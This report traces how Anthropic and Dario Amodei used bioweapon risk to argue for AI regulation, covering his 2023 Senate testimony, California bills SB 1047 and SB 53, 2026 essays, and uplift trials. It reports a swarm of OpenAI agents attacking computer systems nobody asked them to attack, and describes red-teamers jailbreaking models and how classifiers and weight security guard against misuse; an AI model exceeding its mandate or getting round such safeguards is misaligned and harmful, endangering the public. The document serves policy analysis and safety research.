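# Bioweapon risk in Anthropic's case for regulating frontier AI

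## What did Dario Amodei tell the Senate about AI and bioweapons in July 2023?

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune (2023). Since July 2023, Amodei and the company have argued that advanced AI could help unskilled people make biological weapons, and that this is a reason to regulate the companies that build such AI.

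*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and usually describes weapons. *Uplift* is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available means, usually the internet.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) requires stronger safeguards as its models' capabilities become more dangerous. Anthropic (2023) published the first version that September, aimed at catastrophes that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A later version set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Stricter safeguards apply once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use these weapons. The policy remains voluntary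 (Anthropic, 2026).

Amodei made the bioweapons argument to Congress on 25 July 2023, before the RSP existed. He was testifying at a hearing on principles for regulating AI, held by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other two witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Four days earlier, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Amodei submitted written testimony and read out a shorter statement, and the two differ on one important point.

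### Why biology

In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks, which were already present or about to arrive, were bias, privacy, copyright, false statements and propaganda. He expected medium-term risks in two to three years, when models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. Long-term risks came from increasingly autonomous systems and, at the extreme, included a threat to humanity as a whole.

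Amodei asked the senators to focus mainly on the medium-term risks. In his spoken testimony, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he cited their "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He did not dismiss the long-term risks, and had signed a public statement about them, as had Bengio and Russell. But he called them abstract and distant, which made them hard to address through policy. He wrote that it might be best to approach them indirectly, through nearer risks "that serve as practice for them".

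Amodei thought bioweapons were both a pressing danger and a good place for regulation to start. Near the end of the hearing he described tests for particular hazards as a "scaffolding", meaning that a regulator that starts by testing for one hazard can end up testing for many. The next day, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic added that governments already have experience with national security, and that the same methods would probably help with slower-moving problems such as deceptive models. The regulation he wanted was therefore much broader than his evidence for it, which was almost all about biology.

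Amodei based his two-to-three-year forecast partly on a calculation about computing. He measured the power of an AI system, roughly, as the number of chips used to train it, times their speed, times the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, while chip speed was doubling every one to two years and algorithmic efficiency about every year. Together, these rates imply growth of roughly 6- to 20-fold a year, or 30- to 8,000-fold over two to three years. Because the calculation covered only computing, Amodei also needed evidence that models become more useful to an attacker with bioweapons as they grow, and he relied on a study for that.

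### The six-month study

Amodei told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that this scarcity helps keep the public safe. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether the models of the time could supply that knowledge. They found that the models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He called these abilities the first, nascent signs of risk.

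Anthropic gave more detail on the method in a post the next day. Experts spent more than 150 hours questioning the model and learning to "jailbreak" it, or get around its refusals. They used a special interface without the public product's monitoring, so they were testing what the model could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. Expert-level answers were rare in most of the areas they studied but common in others, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some new tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

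Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that the outside experts came from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm. The *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) described the work that December. The team wrote several dozen questions covering the whole technical path to a weapon and asked each one at least ten times, because a model's answers vary. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

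Casagrande's team also put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions of the models that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Amodei used the same kind of comparison to support his forecast a week after the hearing, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that if you compare the best models with their predecessors and follow the trend, there is "a real problem" in two or three years. If Casagrande's comparison was the main evidence for that trend, Amodei was extrapolating two or three years ahead from about one year of improvement.

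None of this measured uplift. Casagrande acknowledged that the red-teaming could not settle whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot supplied it any better than a search engine or a library. Anthropic listed the comparison with a search engine as an experiment still to run. Casagrande reported early results from one such comparison, led by the research institute RAND, in which teams planned an attack on paper with or without a model. Teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan, but there was no significant difference on the scientific side, which was closer to what Amodei had warned about. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams.

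Amodei told Patel that some of the "missing pieces" were scattered across many textbooks and others were in no textbook, such as knowing what has gone wrong when a laboratory procedure fails. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists, told Semafor that AI might some day replace part of the experts' work but could not reproduce what people learn by working in a laboratory.

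Outsiders could not check the study and had to take Anthropic's word for its findings. Amodei described them to the subcommittee only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a private briefing. He said that the officials already briefed had all found the results disquieting. Secrecy made sense here because a public list of what a model gets right would be useful to an attacker.

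In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn reviewed the biorisk citations in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source models. 1a3orn wrote that Anthropic's statements were the best evidence in the set, but that they rested on data nobody outside the company could see. That is slightly overstated, because Gryphon's staff had worked on the study and officials had heard about it. But Casagrande's public statement contained no scores, and Anthropic declined to tell Semafor anything more.

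### What exactly did he predict?

In the central sentence of his written testimony, Amodei wrote that extrapolating from current systems to those expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that AI systems would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are ...". This, he wrote, could give a much wider range of people the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack.

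Amodei presented this as a risk if nobody added safeguards, not as a certainty. He was forecasting what models would be able to do, not that anyone would carry out an attack. Whether the forecast came true depends largely on what later tests of Anthropic's models showed.

Amodei spoke less precisely than he wrote. His oral statement left out the condition about guardrails and ended with "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Later he urged the senators to "target 2025, 2026", and saw some chance of 2024. He was more cautious with Patel, saying that the probability was not 100% and "It could be 50-50."

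Reporters shortened the forecast further:

- For Reuters, Bartz (2023), in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, quoted the finding that AI tools can fill in some steps but not the words "incompletely and unreliably". The story gave no date for the danger. It also ran the end of the forecast into the next sentence, so that the "grave threat" to national security sounded like a present fact. Bartz did report Amodei's view that AI could not yet help build a weapon.
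- The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* had Amodei fearing AI-made bioweapons "in as little as two years". Further down, the risk became something he "predicted".
- The Washington Times (2023) opened with a warning that AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons, though the body of the article kept the phrase "substantial risk".
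- Fox News led with attacks that AI might make possible within a few years, then quoted the spoken forecast in full.

All four omit the condition about safeguards, and Amodei is partly to blame because he had not said it aloud. The wording mattered because press coverage helped set the policy agenda. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) traces some of the policy attention to this subject to a flurry of media reports, many featuring the heads of AI companies and think tanks.

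### What he asked Congress to do

Anthropic had already responded to its findings by training its models to be less willing to answer dangerous biology questions and building systems to catch users who asked them. Amodei argued that legislation was needed because other people would not be so careful. Someone with bad intentions could build a model from scratch, steal one from a company's servers, or adapt an open-source model once a powerful enough one was available. He made three requests.

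Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to chips to trained models. He said companies building frontier systems, including his own, "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" when storing their models.

The second was compulsory testing and auditing. Amodei compared the models of the near future to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill if they are badly designed or misused. Developers would test a new model at regular points during training and again before release, giving priority to national security risks such as biology. The tests could also cover bias, privacy, misinformation and the ability of an autonomous system to escape control. Some companies had already agreed to this kind of testing under the voluntary White House commitments. Amodei wanted Congress to consider requiring it for all models and keeping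 those that failed off the market. At the hearing he called this "prior restraint", and agreed that the government would also need a way to recall a model if the tests had missed something.

Third, he asked for funding for the science of testing AI, which he wrote was in its infancy. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, oversee the work. He also backed a proposed National AI Research Resource, which could pay for public-interest research on testing. He told Blumenthal that without reliable measurements, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

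Amodei presented the three as parts of one plan. Control of the supply chain would protect the American lead, the lead would let Congress regulate American companies strictly, and better measurement would make those strict rules effective. He also acknowledged "a real possibility" that rigorous standards would slow AI development substantially because AI systems are so hard to control, and he wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead race to be the first able to deploy such systems safely.

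### How the senators responded

In his opening remarks, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, noted that some witnesses put the worst biological dangers two years away, and added that it might be less. He dismissed the White House commitments as "unspecific and unenforceable" and wanted a new federal body with real enforcement powers.

Blumenthal also conflated two risks that Amodei had distinguished. He said the witnesses all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, and imagined a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own". Amodei had warned about people using AI to make weapons. He replied that truly autonomous models were further away than the biological risks, though perhaps not by much.

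The other three senators who spoke did not ask about biological weapons, despite the Reuters headline. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press reported as $300 million and at least 10% of the company. Hawley said that control of AI by a few giant companies was the real nightmare. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election material and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn raised privacy and the livelihoods of Nashville musicians.

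Amodei returned to his timetable for biological risk when Hawley asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the chip supply. He said that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years, while some of the "very scary applications" were two to three years away.

Amodei had no strong view on Blumenthal's proposal for a new agency. He said that either a new agency or wider powers for existing ones would work, but "whatever we do, it has to happen fast".

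## How much did Anthropic's positions on actual laws rest on bioweapons?

Anthropic's positions on actual laws rested on bioweapons less than the 2023 testimony would suggest. When Anthropic later took positions on particular bills, it mentioned biology alongside cyberattacks or left it out. Amodei returned to biology in his 2026 essays, but by that autumn he was arguing mainly from the danger of losing control of AI. Anthropic changed its mind over the same three years about how strict the law should be, and its view of the biological danger explains little of that change.

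### SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to regulate the developers of the largest AI models. The version before the Assembly in July 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Each developer would have had to write a *safety and security protocol* (SSP), a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan's tests would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. The state could also have sued a developer for large penalties before any harm had happened, which Anthropic called *pre-harm enforcement*.

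On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a "support if amended" letter, signed by Hank Dempsey, its lead on state and local policy. Dempsey mentioned biology once, in parentheses, giving "cyberattacks or bioweapons production" as examples of large-scale misuse. To show that such harm was near, he cited Amodei's Senate testimony. Amodei had written of a "substantial risk" if nobody added safeguards, but Dempsey dropped the condition and wrote of "a strong likelihood" that AI systems would soon be capable of catastrophic harm.

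Anthropic wanted to remove most of the state's power to act before a disaster. Companies would still have to publish an SSP, but they would decide what went into it. The state could intervene beforehand only if a company failed to publish or follow its SSP, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the SSP in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company whose poor SSP had contributed to the disaster could share liability even if someone else had misused its model. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division, which it considered unnecessary with so little left to enforce in advance.

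Dempsey's main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders spent months drafting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience building frontier models might require the wrong things. Dempsey also explained why an AI developer should answer for its customers' crimes when a laptop maker does not. The laptop maker can't realistically prevent the misuse, but a developer can train its model to refuse.

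Legislators adopted many of these amendments. They removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed pre-harm enforcement, although the Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm occurred and another state agency could set binding requirements for auditors. On 21 August, in a letter signed this time by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Amodei added that the company was "not certain of this", and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

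Amodei again paired biology with cyber. He wrote that Anthropic's work with experts in both fields pointed to serious misuse, perhaps in as little as one to three years. His 2023 forecast for biology had been two to three years. Both forecast periods begin in mid-2025, but the later one ends in August 2027, about a year after the first.

He also argued that AI's rapid progress made some regulation urgent but would soon make any detailed rule out of date. He thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had settled on good practice. Until then, he wanted companies to disclose their plans and to have a financial reason to make those plans work. He wrote that disclosure alone would not be enough, because companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

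Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone was using them in risky settings. He then set up a working group to recommend a different approach, and it reported in June 2025.

### SB 53

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called its approach "very light-touch". Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

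Anthropic endorsed the bill that September in a public statement that referred to catastrophic risks only in general. The statement doesn't mention biology, cyberattacks or any other specific threat, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic had become less worried about biology in particular. The company based its argument on competition. Without the law, it wrote, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals.

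The bill itself does cover bioweapons. As amended on 5 September 2025, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must contribute in at least one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
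- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a chatbot that repeats an alarming passage from a textbook doesn't count. That makes the definition close to a legal version of uplift.

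But SB 53 requires no particular safeguard against bioweapons. A developer can weaken or drop its protections by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic wrote that companies' safety commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly". In the same post, Anthropic called for a federal transparency law and did list biological harms among the risks that companies should have to address.

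### The proposals of 2026

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses biological weapons at much greater length than either of the SB 1047 letters. Among the ways individuals or small groups might use AI to cause destruction, he called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". He ranked it above cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. He was probably even more worried about governments or companies using AI to seize power. Yet he asked for little new law. He wanted to begin with transparency rules like those in SB 53 and write stricter ones when the evidence was clearer. He thought the time for a targeted law on bioweapons "may be approaching soon".

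By June Amodei wanted much more, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now "clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation. He proposed requiring outside evaluators to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that President Trump had already issued an executive order on AI and that Amodei thought it should go further.

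Amodei's main evidence for this change was about computer security. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". In a footnote, he added that severe biological risks might be harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and the death toll could be much higher. He gave this as an example of what might one day justify even stricter measures.

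The legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay contains its most detailed requests on biology. It lists biological weapons first among the four risks. It also includes a long program of public defenses that would help against natural outbreaks as well as attacks:

- Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen requests for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are.
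- Governments would build monitoring systems able to spot an unfamiliar pathogen early.
- They would also stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers and pay for research on antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

Most of these measures have nothing to do with regulating AI companies. Anthropic included them because a released pathogen copies itself and spreads, so a small failure of prevention can become a large one without further effort by the attacker.

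In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason was about biology. Amodei had new material on biological misuse, but he named bioterrorism only in a list of AI's risks, with a link to a threat report that Anthropic had just published. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the 154-page report described cases in which scientific researchers had used the company's models to develop such weapons.

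Later that month, Amodei asked the UN Security Council, whose members agree on little, to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He had explained in January that he was skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, but that treaties against biological weapons already exist and "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

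The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. None is specific to biology, which is covered under testing. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would have to test frontier models for "risks related to biology, cybersecurity, loss of control" and other national security threats, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The government could block a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release. A newsletter post about the essay, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), described the testing and pacing rules together as close to a license to train.

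Bioweapon risk gives only weak support for the power to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. A would-be attacker can't ask an unreleased model for help without stealing it or having access from inside the company. The case for this power rests mostly on the fear that the model itself will do something dangerous.

### What changed and what did not

| Date | Position | On biology | What the law should do |
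|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Senate testimony (Amodei) | The main danger, two to three years away without safeguards | Require testing and keep models that fail off the market |
| July 2024 | First SB 1047 letter (Anthropic) | One example, next to cyberattacks | Require published plans and impose liability after a catastrophe, with no new agency |
| August 2024 | Second SB 1047 letter (Anthropic) | Paired with cyber, one to three years away | Require disclosure and give companies incentives, with prescriptive rules perhaps later |
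| September 2025 | SB 53 endorsement (Anthropic) | Not mentioned | Require disclosure |
| January 2026 | Essay (Amodei) | The worst form of misuse for destruction | Start with transparency, with a bioweapons law perhaps soon |
| June 2026 | Essay (Amodei) | One of four risks, expected to follow cyber | Require outside testing and allow the government to block releases |
| September 2026 | Essay (Amodei) | One item in a list of risks | Help slow the pace of development and require embedded evaluators |
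| November 2026 | Essay (Amodei) | One of the risks to test for | Allow the government to block releases and training, and limit the speed of AI that improves AI |

Anthropic asked for strict rules in 2023, light ones in 2024 and 2025, and strict ones again from June 2026. Amodei compared AI with aviation at each stage. In 2023 he told senators that AI, like cars and airplanes, needed compulsory safety tests. In 2024 he told Newsom that prescriptive rules suit mature industries "such as aerospace or automobiles", and that AI was not yet mature. In June 2026 he proposed the Federal Aviation Administration as the model for regulating AI.

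In the June essay, Amodei explained the lighter period by saying that nobody could tell in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so Anthropic decided that transparency was the right approach for the time. That explanation leaves out what he had asked of Congress in July 2023. He also wrote that transparency and similar measures "have felt like all that was possible". That fits 2025 better than 2024, when California was debating a stricter bill and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it. But Dempsey argued that a narrower bill would attract wider support, so politics may have played some part in 2024 too.

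Bioweapon risk can't explain the return to strict rules in June. In January Amodei already thought that AI models might have the knowledge to take someone through the whole process of making a biological weapon, and he still wanted to start with transparency. The new evidence he cited between January and June was about cyberattacks. He might soon have asked for a law on bioweapons anyway, since he had written that the time for one was near, but it would have been narrower than the law he proposed.

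### Why a danger might need a law

Amodei also needed a reason to think companies wouldn't deal with a dangerous product on their own, and he gave it most fully in January. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has used classifiers, programs that detect and block answers related to bioweapons, on its more capable models. On some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model for users. A competitor without them could charge less or keep the difference. If its model then helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who had never dealt with the company.

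Economists call a cost of this kind a negative externality. Amodei also feared a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if all the companies kept them. Anthropic had made versions of this argument before. In July 2024 Dempsey wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic argued from competitive pressure when it endorsed SB 53. In November 2026 Amodei warned that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk. Anthropic's positions rely on this argument more consistently than on bioweapons, and it applies equally to any other safeguard that costs money and protects outsiders.

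The evidence for it is weaker than the reasoning. Amodei gave no example of a company removing its classifiers, and he acknowledged that some competitors had added them without a law. A 5% cost gives companies a fairly small incentive to drop classifiers, though it also means that a law requiring them would impose a fairly small burden. He was worried about what companies would do later, as competition became fiercer.

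If he is right, every frontier developer should face some binding rule, but that rule could take several forms. Disclosure helps less if customers, employees and the press don't notice or don't care enough to punish a company that drops its protections, as Amodei had told Newsom a year before Anthropic endorsed a disclosure law.

Liability is a more direct answer to an externality because it makes the company pay for the harm. It works badly for the largest harms because no company could compensate the families of a million people. Once the damages exceed what a company can pay, a worse catastrophe costs it nothing extra. Dempsey wrote that companies skeptical of catastrophic risk could ignore it "at their own peril", but a biological attack would mostly endanger people outside the company.

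The remaining option is to let a regulator stop a dangerous model before release, which suits a harm that nobody can undo. But the regulator must be able to tell which models are dangerous and which safeguards work, and Dempsey objected in 2024 that nobody could do this reliably. Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses this by letting an agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and possibly only through the courts. This approach still depends on the quality of the evaluations, and Anthropic acknowledged there that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

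## What did the tests behind Claude Opus 4's stricter safeguards show?

The tests showed that Claude Opus 4 helped novices write much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but not that a novice could carry out such a plan. Anthropic could no longer rule that out, so it released the model on 22 May 2025 under its strictest safeguards so far. That summer, a much larger trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit from Opus 4 and rival models of the time.

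### The decision of May 2025

The Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under level 2 or below. Level 2 includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3, or *ASL-3*, adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model. When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that the policy requires ASL-3 for any model that reaches the CBRN threshold, and for any model that the company hasn't shown to be far enough below it.

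Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025), the report on testing published with the model, that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It called ASL-3 "a precautionary, provisional action" and said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. It ruled out the need for ASL-4, which concerns help for state weapons programs, and kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

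Anthropic had made part of the decision to use the stricter ASL-3 protections before it had Opus 4's test results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put them on its next top model even if it had not yet found them necessary, so that they would be working before they were needed. The use of ASL-3 is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Opus 4 was, and the test results are better evidence.

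The main protection against misuse is the classifiers, which check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems look for misuse the classifiers missed, and Anthropic pays outside researchers who find ways around the safeguards. Vetted organizations can get exemptions for legitimate research.

Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could run the model without classifiers. Anthropic protects the weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

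ASL-3's measures against misuse deliberately cover only CBRN weapons. They aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or to stop every jailbreak. Anthropic concentrated on jailbreaks that work reliably across a series of dangerous questions, because the experts it consulted thought that most of the danger lay in help over a long period. The security controls are mainly meant to stop capable criminals and other non-state groups, not governments.

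### What Anthropic measured

The test closest to Amodei's 2023 warning was a planning trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps.

The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, with margins of error of 11 to 13 percentage points. Anthropic calculated that people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model. The figure for Sonnet 3.7 had been 1.53.

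Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below both limits, but Anthropic judged it too close to the lower one to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable because the groups were so small. If both averages could be off by 13 points, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3.

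However, no model could have reached the upper limit, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4. The trial could make Anthropic more or less worried, but it could not show significant additional risk by the company's own standard.

Every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the groups with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer.

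The RAND planning study, whose early results Casagrande had described in 2023, found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. Anthropic attributed its own trial's different result to better models. That is plausible, since Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 in that trial.

Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results:

| Test | Result for Opus 4 | Anthropic's limit | Did Opus 4 reach it? |
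|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.53 times the internet-only score | Above 2.8 times | No |
| First long virology task | 0.83 | Above 0.80 | Yes |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | Above 0.80 | No, but too high to rule out concern |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Above the expert average | 22.1%, the expert average | Yes, as Sonnet 3.7 had |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 | No |

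The long virology tasks, which the model worked through on its own, gave the clearest sign of a change. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.64 on them. The illustrated questions about troubleshooting laboratory problems no longer separated safer models from more dangerous ones because all the recent Claude models beat the experts. On the bioweapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than two older Claude models, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

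Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

### From the page to the laboratory

None of these tests involved laboratory work. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how far success on them would carry over to the real world, partly because experts disagree about the importance of *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions.

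In 2024 Anthropic had run a small *wet-lab trial*, in which people do real but harmless laboratory tasks. Eight people followed basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift from Claude, and both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller barrier than many people thought. The trial was too small and its tasks too basic to settle that, and Anthropic helped sponsor a larger one.

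*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of that trial. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

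The tasks were harmless versions of the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use. Funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic contributed, and from Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. Both funders advised on the study's design but had no authority over it.

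Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, making no difference, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

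There were some signs of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

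That result differs greatly from what the quizzes suggested. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But whoever writes a quiz question has already worked out what matters and put it in the right technical terms, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, and recognize a bad answer.

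The models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn physical technique better by watching it.

AI can improve written plans more easily because a model can supply much of what the grader is looking for, and the plan doesn't have to work in practice. Other computer-based tasks have the same advantage. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI did substantially better than those with only the internet.

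The laboratory trial could understate or overstate the risk. Its participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. A determined attacker might practice for much longer. But the organizers provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, some simplified. An attacker would have to find the equipment and materials and make all the steps work together.

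### What has changed since 2025

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei estimated that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some areas. Anthropic's planning trial had found a similar ratio, but between grades on a written plan rather than chances of success. Laboratory results published in February 2026 are consistent with mid-2025 models doubling the chance of success on a typical task, but make a tripling unlikely.

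Anthropic has since released much stronger models. In April 2026 it published two uplift trials with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, part of an online digest of the system card, the participants were biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. None produced a plan for the catastrophic scenario that graders thought was both credible and greatly improved by the model. In the virology trial, people using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, according to *Section 2* of the same digest. These results provide little evidence about novices, who know much less to begin with.

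Anthropic now separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

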